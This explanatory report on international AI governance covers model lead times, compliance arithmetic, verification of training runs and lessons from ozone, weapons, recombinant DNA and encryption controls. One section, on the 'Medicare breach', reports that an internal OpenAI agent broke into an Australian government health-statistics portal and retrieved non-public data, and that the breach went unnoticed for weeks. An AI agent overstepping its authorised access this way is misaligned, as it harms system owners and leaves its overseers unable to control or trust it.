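A lag of four to seven months helps defenders only if they can use the closed model during that time. Software companies can then find and fix flaws in their own products and release updates before an open model has the same skills. The Firefox experiment shows that they must also deliver each fix quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The lag is too short to help some organisations much, such as a hospital that needs years to replace old equipment.

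AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity, and other dangers may leave even less time to spare. A software company can send an update to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine or a better way to screen DNA orders takes much longer to introduce.

Regulators have time to test a new closed model, warn the operators of important systems and use existing powers, but not to pass a law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and the recent delay to its rules for high-risk uses is more than twice as long as AISI's longest estimate. Legislators therefore need to decide in advance what will happen when a model reaches a dangerous level, including who can delay an open release and on what evidence.

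Regulators should also start preparing when the closed model is released. AISI published its comparison in July 2026, five months after the release of the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched on AISI's short tasks. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.2.

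## Why is it hard for states to agree on common rules?

A government can restrict a model at home, but it cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a similar one a few months later. Many proposals for governing AI therefore depend on several countries adopting the same rules. Governments have met often since 2023 to discuss common rules but have accepted very few legal duties. Agreement is hard partly because many countries are involved, but probably more because of the incentives of the most powerful ones.

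### How numbers matter

Suppose an agreement works only if every party obeys it, and each party obeys with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n parties obey is:

P = pⁿ

If each party independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 86% for three parties but only 21% for thirty. For all 193 members of the United Nations, it is about one in 20,000. For thirty parties to reach 86%, each would have to cut its risk of breaking the rules from 5% to 0.5%.

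Real governments watch one another, and one that sees a rival cheating may cheat too, so their decisions aren't independent. For the same p, this makes full compliance more likely than the formula suggests, but violations also tend to happen together, and the agreement may collapse all at once.

The formula also assumes that a single violation makes the whole agreement fail. If a thirty-country agreement still works with up to three violators, its chance of success rises from 21% to 94%. The first question about any AI risk is therefore whether one violator can undo everyone else's work.

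### Weakest links and total effort

The economist Scott Barrett sorts international problems by whose effort decides the outcome. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) is about benefits, such as a stable climate, that every country enjoys whether or not it helps provide them. So each country has a reason to leave the work to others, and there is no world government to make it contribute.

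For some of these problems, the result depends on the weakest participant. Polio can spread again from the last country that fails to eliminate it, however well the others have done. For other problems, the result depends on total effort. Greenhouse gas emissions add up across the world, so a small country that refuses to cut its own makes little difference. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces a later table in which Barrett adds three more types: problems that one good effort can solve, those that need mutual restraint, and those that need only a common standard.

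AI risks can be sorted in the same way, though some of the placings are debatable.

| What decides the outcome | AI examples | Can one violator undo the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest participant | Open release of a model that helps people make a pandemic virus; loss of control over a very capable system | Yes |
| Total effort | AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks | No, each country that acts reduces the harm |
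| The best single effort | Inventing a reliable safety test | No, one success helps everyone if the inventor shares it |
| Mutual restraint | Autonomous weapons; a race to build the most powerful systems | Often, because rivals respond |
| A common standard | Safety standards for robots; marks on AI-generated content | No, most countries gain by joining |

A weakest-link problem in AI doesn't yet involve every country, because a country without a capable developer cannot release a dangerous new model. But more countries will matter as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. If an agreement at first needs two countries to comply and later needs ten, the chance that all of them comply drops from 90% to 60%, even if each country's chance of complying stays the same.

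Enforcement also gets harder with more parties. Barrett argues that threatening to punish a violator works only if the punishment is severe and the others would carry it out. Two countries can each threaten to stop complying if the other does. In a large group, the remaining members would often lose more by abandoning the agreement than by tolerating one violator, so their threat is not credible. If twenty countries had agreed to keep dangerous model weights secret and one published them, the other nineteen would probably not respond by publishing theirs.

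A problem is easier to solve when one good effort is enough. If a safety test is worth more to the country that gains most from it than it costs to develop, that country has a reason to pay for it alone, even though everyone else benefits for free. Otherwise, several countries have to share the cost. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the great powers in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They suggest that these powers might pay for some safety work simply to protect themselves, but add that uncoordinated decisions could speed up a race between them.

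### Why the leading states hold back

The United States and China would give up the most under a common limit because they are ahead. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, describes both as hoping to build AI so capable that its owner would gain an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes such an advantage is possible will see slowing down alone as the worst outcome. Both governments may therefore keep racing even if each would prefer that both slow down.

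GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a research review, points out that racing to develop AI isn't always harmful, because it can bring useful AI sooner. Racing becomes dangerous when a developer's own interests diverge from everyone's interest in safety.

According to the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, "those with the greatest leverage to regulate AI have the least interest" in doing it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which quotes him, argues that coordination will be harder for AI than it was for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But its argument is informal and covers only systems near or above human-level general intelligence.

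The US government's reluctance to regulate AI has also proved less firm than it seemed. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the government preferred to protect its AI industry from any regulation. Three months later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

AI's military value is another obstacle. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in an enemy's, so a government cannot easily give up the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. Armed forces also want to keep their AI capabilities secret, so negotiators have usually left military AI out. The EU's AI Act exempts it, the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national defence, and the UN's scientific panel on AI covers only non-military uses. These exemptions made the texts easier to agree on, but they leave out one of the areas where rival governments have most reason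 to fear each other.

### Unequal capacity and different values

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, and they worry more about being left behind. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a UN meeting in July 2026 where governments and companies discussed the risks of the widening gap with the United States and China. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many developing countries prioritize access to computing power and training data over writing their own rules. A treaty that offered them only restrictions would have little appeal.

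Regulators are short of resources even in rich countries. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the roughly €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce the AI Act with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. This comparison overstates the problem, because a regulator doesn't need to spend as much as the companies it regulates. But few regulators have the staff and computing power they need to test a leading model without relying on the developer's word.

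Singh, Dua and Shehu think smaller countries have more influence than this suggests. More than 60 countries and international organisations have published AI policies. In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, the three used software to find shared topics in such policies, and concluded that the leading powers set the agenda less clearly than scholars once assumed. Policy documents are good evidence of what governments care about, but much weaker evidence of who could stop a dangerous training run, for which the location of the chips matters more.

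Governments also disagree about what counts as harm. Many European governments would regard China's "core socialist values" rule for AI services as censorship. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, argued that theorists should separate outcomes that people everywhere want from outcomes that a particular moral theory recommends. Almost no government wants a terrorist to use AI to build a virus, so a narrow agreement on that risk should be easier to reach than one on free speech or privacy.

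### Do AI companies leave or withhold products?

Governments worry that strict rules will lead to regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to countries with looser rules. There is plenty of evidence that companies withhold or delay products because of rules, but much less evidence that they move.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, two months after launching it in most of the world. In 2024 Meta kept models that could interpret images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation, and the licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using those versions. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them in spring 2025.

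Companies have a reason to blame regulators for delays, since this may persuade voters that the rules are too burdensome. Most of these products eventually reached Europe, which suggests that companies find it hard to abandon a market of about 450 million people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and withdrew the remark within days.

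Uber is a clear case of a company moving AI work to escape a rule. In December 2016 it was testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the $150 permit California required. When the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which had almost no rules for such tests. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there.

Frontier AI laboratories are hard to move, and no leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters to avoid AI safety rules. The Chinese-founded company behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but American limits on investment and chips seem to have mattered more than any safety law. Even after the move, Chinese officials reviewed the company's sale when Meta agreed to buy it.

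Governments' fear that companies will move to places with weaker rules may therefore matter more than actual moves, since that fear can lead governments to weaken their own rules even if no company leaves. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness partly to industry pressure and the fear of stifling growth.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public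 health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address for the public to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

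Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in a speech to the UN. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

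The case involved one well-known company, OpenAI, and two friendly countries, without the difficulties of a thirty-party treaty. The right people still took three months to find out, because no international rule specified whom OpenAI should contact or how quickly. California's 15-day deadline would not have helped, since companies report to California's officials and the breach may not have been serious enough to require a report.

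A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the delay by only about a month. OpenAI seems to have taken most of the other 54 days to notice what its agent had done, so an agreement would also need to require monitoring. It would have to cover models that companies use only internally, too. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model involved was internal and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, so a rule that applied only after public release would not have covered it.

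### What governments have agreed so far

Most international AI initiatives produce meetings, reports or promises, and only the Council of Europe's convention sets legal duties for how governments deal with AI.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments and companies | Nothing in law; declarations and voluntary promises |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The panel must report every year; governments need not act on it |
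| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing; governments exchange views |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Protect human rights and democracy when public bodies use AI, and address risks from private companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed in July 2026 | Membership of a new body; no known limits on developers |
| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | Major economies, including China | Nothing in law |
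| US–China talks | The two governments | Nothing in law |

The first summit on AI, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration on its risks that both the United States and China signed. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in 2025, and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 again ended with a voluntary declaration. The Seoul promises have had the most lasting effect, because California and New York later passed laws requiring similar plans.

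The UN has the widest membership. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN can do much more than host such discussions, because it decides by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what the least willing country will accept.

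The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed under President Biden, but a signature without ratification creates almost no duties. Each country that joins can choose how to deal with private companies, so two of them may regulate the same developer quite differently.

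China has supported the UN while building its own organisation. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, recommends a system centred on the UN. The following July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) interprets the body as a way for China to promote its own aims for AI governance, especially to developing countries. A Chinese-led body could matter a great deal if it set rules for releasing open-weight models.

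The United States and China, the two leading powers, have agreed on little directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political and doesn't provide for inspections, though it concerns perhaps the one military use of AI that neither side wants. After a later meeting between Xi and President Trump, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that it was valuable because it continued dialogue and produced a shared view of "bottom lines", but that it brought no immediate breakthrough. Xi and Trump met again in September 2026, but a leaders' meeting creates no legal duties by itself, and the two countries still appear to have no treaty that limits either one's AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests by its title that the two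 countries moved further apart that summer.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) blamed the lack of substantive cooperation on competition between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities. All three obstacles remain, although there are now more institutions.

### What could inspectors check?

Rivals will accept a limit more readily if they can tell when someone breaks it. Most proposals for checking start with computing hardware.

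| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most compute a country or company could use | Smuggled or unregistered chips, and what the known ones are doing |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a site has and how hard they are working | Secret sites, and often whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Reports from companies | Training runs, test results and incidents | Anything a company hides or has not noticed |

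Chip counts would have to be very accurate. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 5% of that capacity, the uncounted chips could carry out more than 25 such runs at once.

Checks on registered chips are more promising. If a country secretly used 0.2% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 1,500 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used for the run (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). They would still need a reliable record of what the chip had done. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, so that inspectors can compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run.

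That kind of check is politically difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and American companies also keep these secret. Counting chips is less intrusive, but it cannot show whether the chips are being used for a forbidden training run or just running models for customers. Negotiators would need a method that confirms the size of a run without revealing the model, and engineers would have to convince both governments that neither side could tamper with it.

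Like chip export controls, these methods would do little about open-weight models that are already public. Verification is therefore best suited to an agreement on large new training runs.

### An agreement among the few

Some people in the industry want governments to start with the frontier developers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors.

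Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

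The arithmetic above supports a small agreement. If only the United States and China need to take part, the chance that both comply is 90%, compared with 21% for thirty countries at the same p. Each could credibly threaten to resume its own work if the other broke the agreement. The United States could also begin with a law for its own companies, which doesn't require anyone else's consent.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. This objection is more persuasive against the testing rules than against the waiting period. Anthropic could benefit from tests that smaller competitors would struggle to afford, but the wait would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to build with.

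A more serious doubt is that countries that don't join could catch up. In cybersecurity, closed models are four to seven months ahead of open ones, many of which are Chinese. A wait of two to three months could use up between a quarter and three-quarters of that lead, and a wait before every new generation could eventually use up all of it. The loss might be smaller, since developers who copy from the leaders would have less to copy. Even so, an American government that fears China will want Chinese companies to wait too, which brings back the problem of verification.

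An agreement among a few countries also leaves out most of the people it affects. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it can limit safety cooperation to a few decision-makers. Australia had to deal with the Medicare breach even though it had no frontier developer. Countries like Australia would more easily accept an agreement among a few others if it gave them incident reports and test results.

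### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to make rapid progress towards agreement only when the harm from inaction becomes too serious to ignore, for example after a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. In a crisis, leaders can act faster and opponents find it harder to block them. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which governments agreed on safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

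A crisis can also produce bad rules or none. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They think the outcome of a crisis depends on whether leaders treat it as a shared international problem, whether someone has recognized authority to act, whether institutions for cooperation already exist, and whether the main countries' interests are compatible. They therefore want governments to draft treaty texts in advance, agree on which uses of AI are unacceptable, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up hotlines between rival governments.

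Historical examples are weak evidence for the claim that states agree on common rules only after a crisis, because people remember disasters that led to treaties better than disasters that changed nothing. The Medicare breach, a small recent test of the claim, led to an Australian taskforce, a rapid review and stronger support for a national AI safety law in 2027, but no international agreement. Perhaps the harm was too minor. It may also be easier for a government to write its own law after an incident than to persuade the country where the developer is based to accept common rules.

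Waiting for a crisis is especially risky for weakest-link problems. After an accident at a power station, governments can change how the other stations operate. If the crisis begins with an open-weight model that helps people make a virus, a new treaty could prevent further releases but couldn't undo that one.

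## How were other widely spread technologies governed?

Governments have tried to control widely spread technologies before, and the results range from near-total success to outright failure. Five cases each resemble part of the AI problem: the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, early genetic engineering, and encryption software in the 1990s.

| Technology | Who had to comply | What outsiders could see | Alternative | Main means of control |
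|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | At least 17 producers and millions of users | Production, and gases in the air | Similar but costlier chemicals | Production limits and trade bans |
| Chemical weapons | About 5,500 civilian sites in 80 countries | Plants and trade, but not intentions | Conventional weapons | Declarations, inspections and trade limits |
| Nuclear weapons | About 190 countries | Large plants and nuclear material | Conventional forces or an ally's protection | Accounting for material, and export controls |
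| Recombinant DNA | Hundreds of laboratories | Little without local oversight | Weakened bacteria | Conditions on research grants |
| Strong encryption | Software firms and individual programmers | Almost nothing once it was online | Foreign products | Export licences |

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once in most refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. No government could have supervised every user, and the user industries, which ranged from small repair shops to large electronics companies, were too varied to coordinate. But there were few producers. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) counts 13 producers in the joint safety tests of CFC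 alternatives that began in the late 1980s, and 17 by the mid-1990s.

The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s, resisted regulation for about a decade before supporting international limits in September 1986. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and the threat of stricter American law both contributed, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that profit was also a motive. CFCs no longer earned much, and US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of an American ban on most aerosol uses, while European companies kept selling. DuPont expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs and to face less competition. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

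Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer in stages. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) dates the start of negotiations to 1981. The first treaty, in 1985, called for research and shared data but did not require cuts in CFC use. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the protocol would halve CFC use by the end of the century, and that an industry group expected this to cost the United States at least $1 billion. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

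Two features helped bring in countries that might have stayed out. Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply. Developing countries also had extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund to pay for the change. Part of this money went to a new plant in China that made a substitute, according to C2ES's *Technological change production sector under Montreal Protocol* (2015).

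Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

UNEP, the UN's environment programme, says the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world.

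Relying on the producers also had drawbacks. Falkner shows that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the chemical companies decided what was technically possible. Despite early warnings, the companies chose some substitutes that still damaged ozone a little and others that were powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty again to cover 18 of these substitutes.

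### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. A chemical in some ballpoint-pen inks, for example, is also a raw material for mustard gas. The treaty therefore allows the civilian industry to keep operating but requires governments to declare the relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors.

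At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). Its inspectors visited 200 that year. They inspected the most dangerous sites at a higher rate, visiting 11 of the 28 that handle chemicals with almost no peaceful use and 137 of the 4,441 general chemical plants. At those rates, the most sensitive sites get a visit about every two and a half years and the general plants about every 32. Before 2020 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and the UK government called for a return to that number in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

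National governments do much of the daily work. Britain collects information from about 350 organisations a year and requires a licence for the most toxic chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Other countries are less thorough. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 101 countries eventually reported on 2024, a quarter of them late. Trade records are worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 large transfers between members in 2023. Most are probably bookkeeping differences, but having so many would make a real diversion hard to notice.

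Chemical companies put up with inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. When the US Senate was debating ratification in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' trade association warned that staying out could cost the industry $600 million a year in exports.

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which was everything eight countries had declared in the most dangerous category. This total excludes any weapons that countries did not declare. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and then amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that the country had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have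 been involved. Syria began to give inspectors real cooperation only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. About 190 countries have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but five of them promise not to build nuclear weapons. In return, those countries get access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

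The main obstacle to building a first nuclear weapon is getting the material rather than the knowledge. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope needed for a bomb, while most power reactors use uranium with 3–5% and weapons use about 90%. Raising the percentage requires an industrial plant with specialised equipment, and the main suppliers have coordinated their export controls since India's first nuclear test in 1974.

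The International Atomic Energy Agency audits nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stored material, and look for missing amounts. They plan their work around the approximate quantity from which someone could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency covers roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations.

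This system works best at sites that governments have declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a complex they already visited. The agency then negotiated wider access, but each country could choose whether to accept it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and made it more expensive, but did not stop a determined government.

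### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, needed only an ordinary laboratory. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

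The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, rated from P1 to P4, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A committee at each institution checked the plans. The NIH was not a regulator and could not inspect the whole country, but it funded much of American biology research and could withdraw the money.

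That threat applied even to experiments done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval. He lost US federal research funding as a result.

Researchers benefited from complying because it let them restart their work and helped persuade Congress not to pass a stricter law. The rules did not cover private companies, though most said they would follow them. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from an escaped recombinant organism. The lack of known illness is weaker evidence that the rules worked than it seems, because the original experiments turned out to be less dangerous than their inventors had feared.

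### Encryption

Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could normally export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

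The government could supervise companies that applied for export licences, but not programmers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, and copies were soon circulating abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later exported a new version legally by printing the code in books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning the pages in Europe. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

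Almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies gained from compliance, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions on retail products.

The controls did have some effect while they lasted. Netscape gave most foreign customers a version of its web browser with weaker encryption keys, so ordinary people abroad had poorer protection, although anyone who cared enough could download PGP. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could exploit this.

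### Why some of the controls worked

Controls on ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons worked mostly because each depended on an input that few suppliers made. Governments protected the ozone layer by regulating a few chemical companies instead of millions of refrigerator owners, and they made bombs hard to build by controlling enrichment equipment. Encryption had no such input, because the mathematics was public and any personal computer could run it.

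Trade penalties worked when they fell on countries that stayed out of a treaty, as they did under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties. The encryption rules instead hurt the American companies that obeyed them, because those companies lost business to foreign competitors that the rules didn't cover.

Funders can use their money to govern research only while researchers depend on it. The NIH had this influence in 1976, when universities did most of the research, but lost some of it once biotechnology companies could raise their own money.

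An alternative could also succeed when it was expensive. CFC substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, but CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers hardly noticed. Success seems to depend on how much the final user has to give up.

### An eight-part comparison with AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, which Ali Dasdan first published in December 2025, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. These are the ratings in a later revision.

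| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Whether military and economic motives coincide | Mainly military | Mainly military | They coincide |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited degree | Possible to a limited degree | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, though large-scale compute is partly visible |
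| Damage to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, since leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Entry barriers | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| Time to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan presents the ratings as a personal assessment, not a measurement, and has since revised them. In the first version, Dasdan rated AI as harder to govern on all eight dimensions, with "low" entry barriers and software that nobody could verify. In the revision, Dasdan rates it as harder to govern on "most" dimensions and accepts that outsiders can partly observe large-scale compute.

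The total is less informative than the individual rows. The first three rows all reflect AI's usefulness to both armies and businesses, so the total comes close to counting one difficulty three times. The rating for substitutes is also too sweeping. A country that gave up AI would have no substitute, but a developer that left detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a general-purpose model would lose very few customers.

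Evidence on entry barriers supports the revised rating, because the original "low" was accurate for using and changing models but not for training new ones. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found only twelve developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a few rented chips and change it cheaply.

Even at the frontier, the barrier looks lower than for nuclear weapons. Nine countries took more than 60 years to acquire nuclear weapons, whereas those twelve developers all crossed the 10²⁵ line within about two and a half years of the first. This comparison somewhat overstates how far the followers had caught up, because the leaders had moved further ahead by then and only two of the twelve had a known model above 10²⁶.

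### What carries over to AI

Nuclear controls are the closest precedent for governing the large training runs that produce frontier models. Like nuclear weapons programs, these runs need expensive equipment from a few suppliers and sites that are hard to hide. But the analogy fails on what inspectors would measure. Twenty-five kilograms of bomb-grade uranium are as dangerous now as in 1970, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Highly enriched uranium also has few peaceful uses, so finding some in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a violation. Finding a thousand AI chips there would be weaker evidence, because they might only be running a chatbot.

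DuPont expected to profit from the limits it supported on ozone-depleting chemicals, but the ozone layer is recovering all the same. That leading AI companies support rules that would benefit them is therefore a poor reason to reject those rules. Their self-interest does mean that governments should get independent advice on the details, which they largely failed to do with the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The parallel is incomplete because DuPont could sell another chemical for the same job, while an AI company that has to delay its best model may have nothing equally good to sell in the meantime.

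Once released, open-weight models resemble encryption software, since nobody can recall the copies and foreign suppliers can replace a product that one country restricts. An American ban on publishing weights would probably push users to foreign suppliers, as American export controls on encryption did in the 1990s, because Chinese companies already make the leading open models.

Open AI models differ from PGP in two important ways. First, an open model soon falls behind and its successor takes thousands of chips to train, so governments keep some influence over the next generation, whereas PGP's users did not need an expensive new version every few months. Second, the spread of encryption turned out to be mostly beneficial, since it protects banking, shopping and private messages, but that is little evidence about whether the spread of a model that can help build a virus would be harmless.

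Factory robots are like chemical plants in that there are many of them, but they stay at known addresses. The OPCW's practice of visiting the most dangerous sites often and the rest rarely would suit labour inspectors, who have too few staff to visit every factory. However, a supplier can change a robot after the visit by sending new software, while a chemical plant is much harder to alter from a distance. Robot makers and factory owners also have their own reasons to prevent accidents, whereas chemical inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a government is hiding a weapon.

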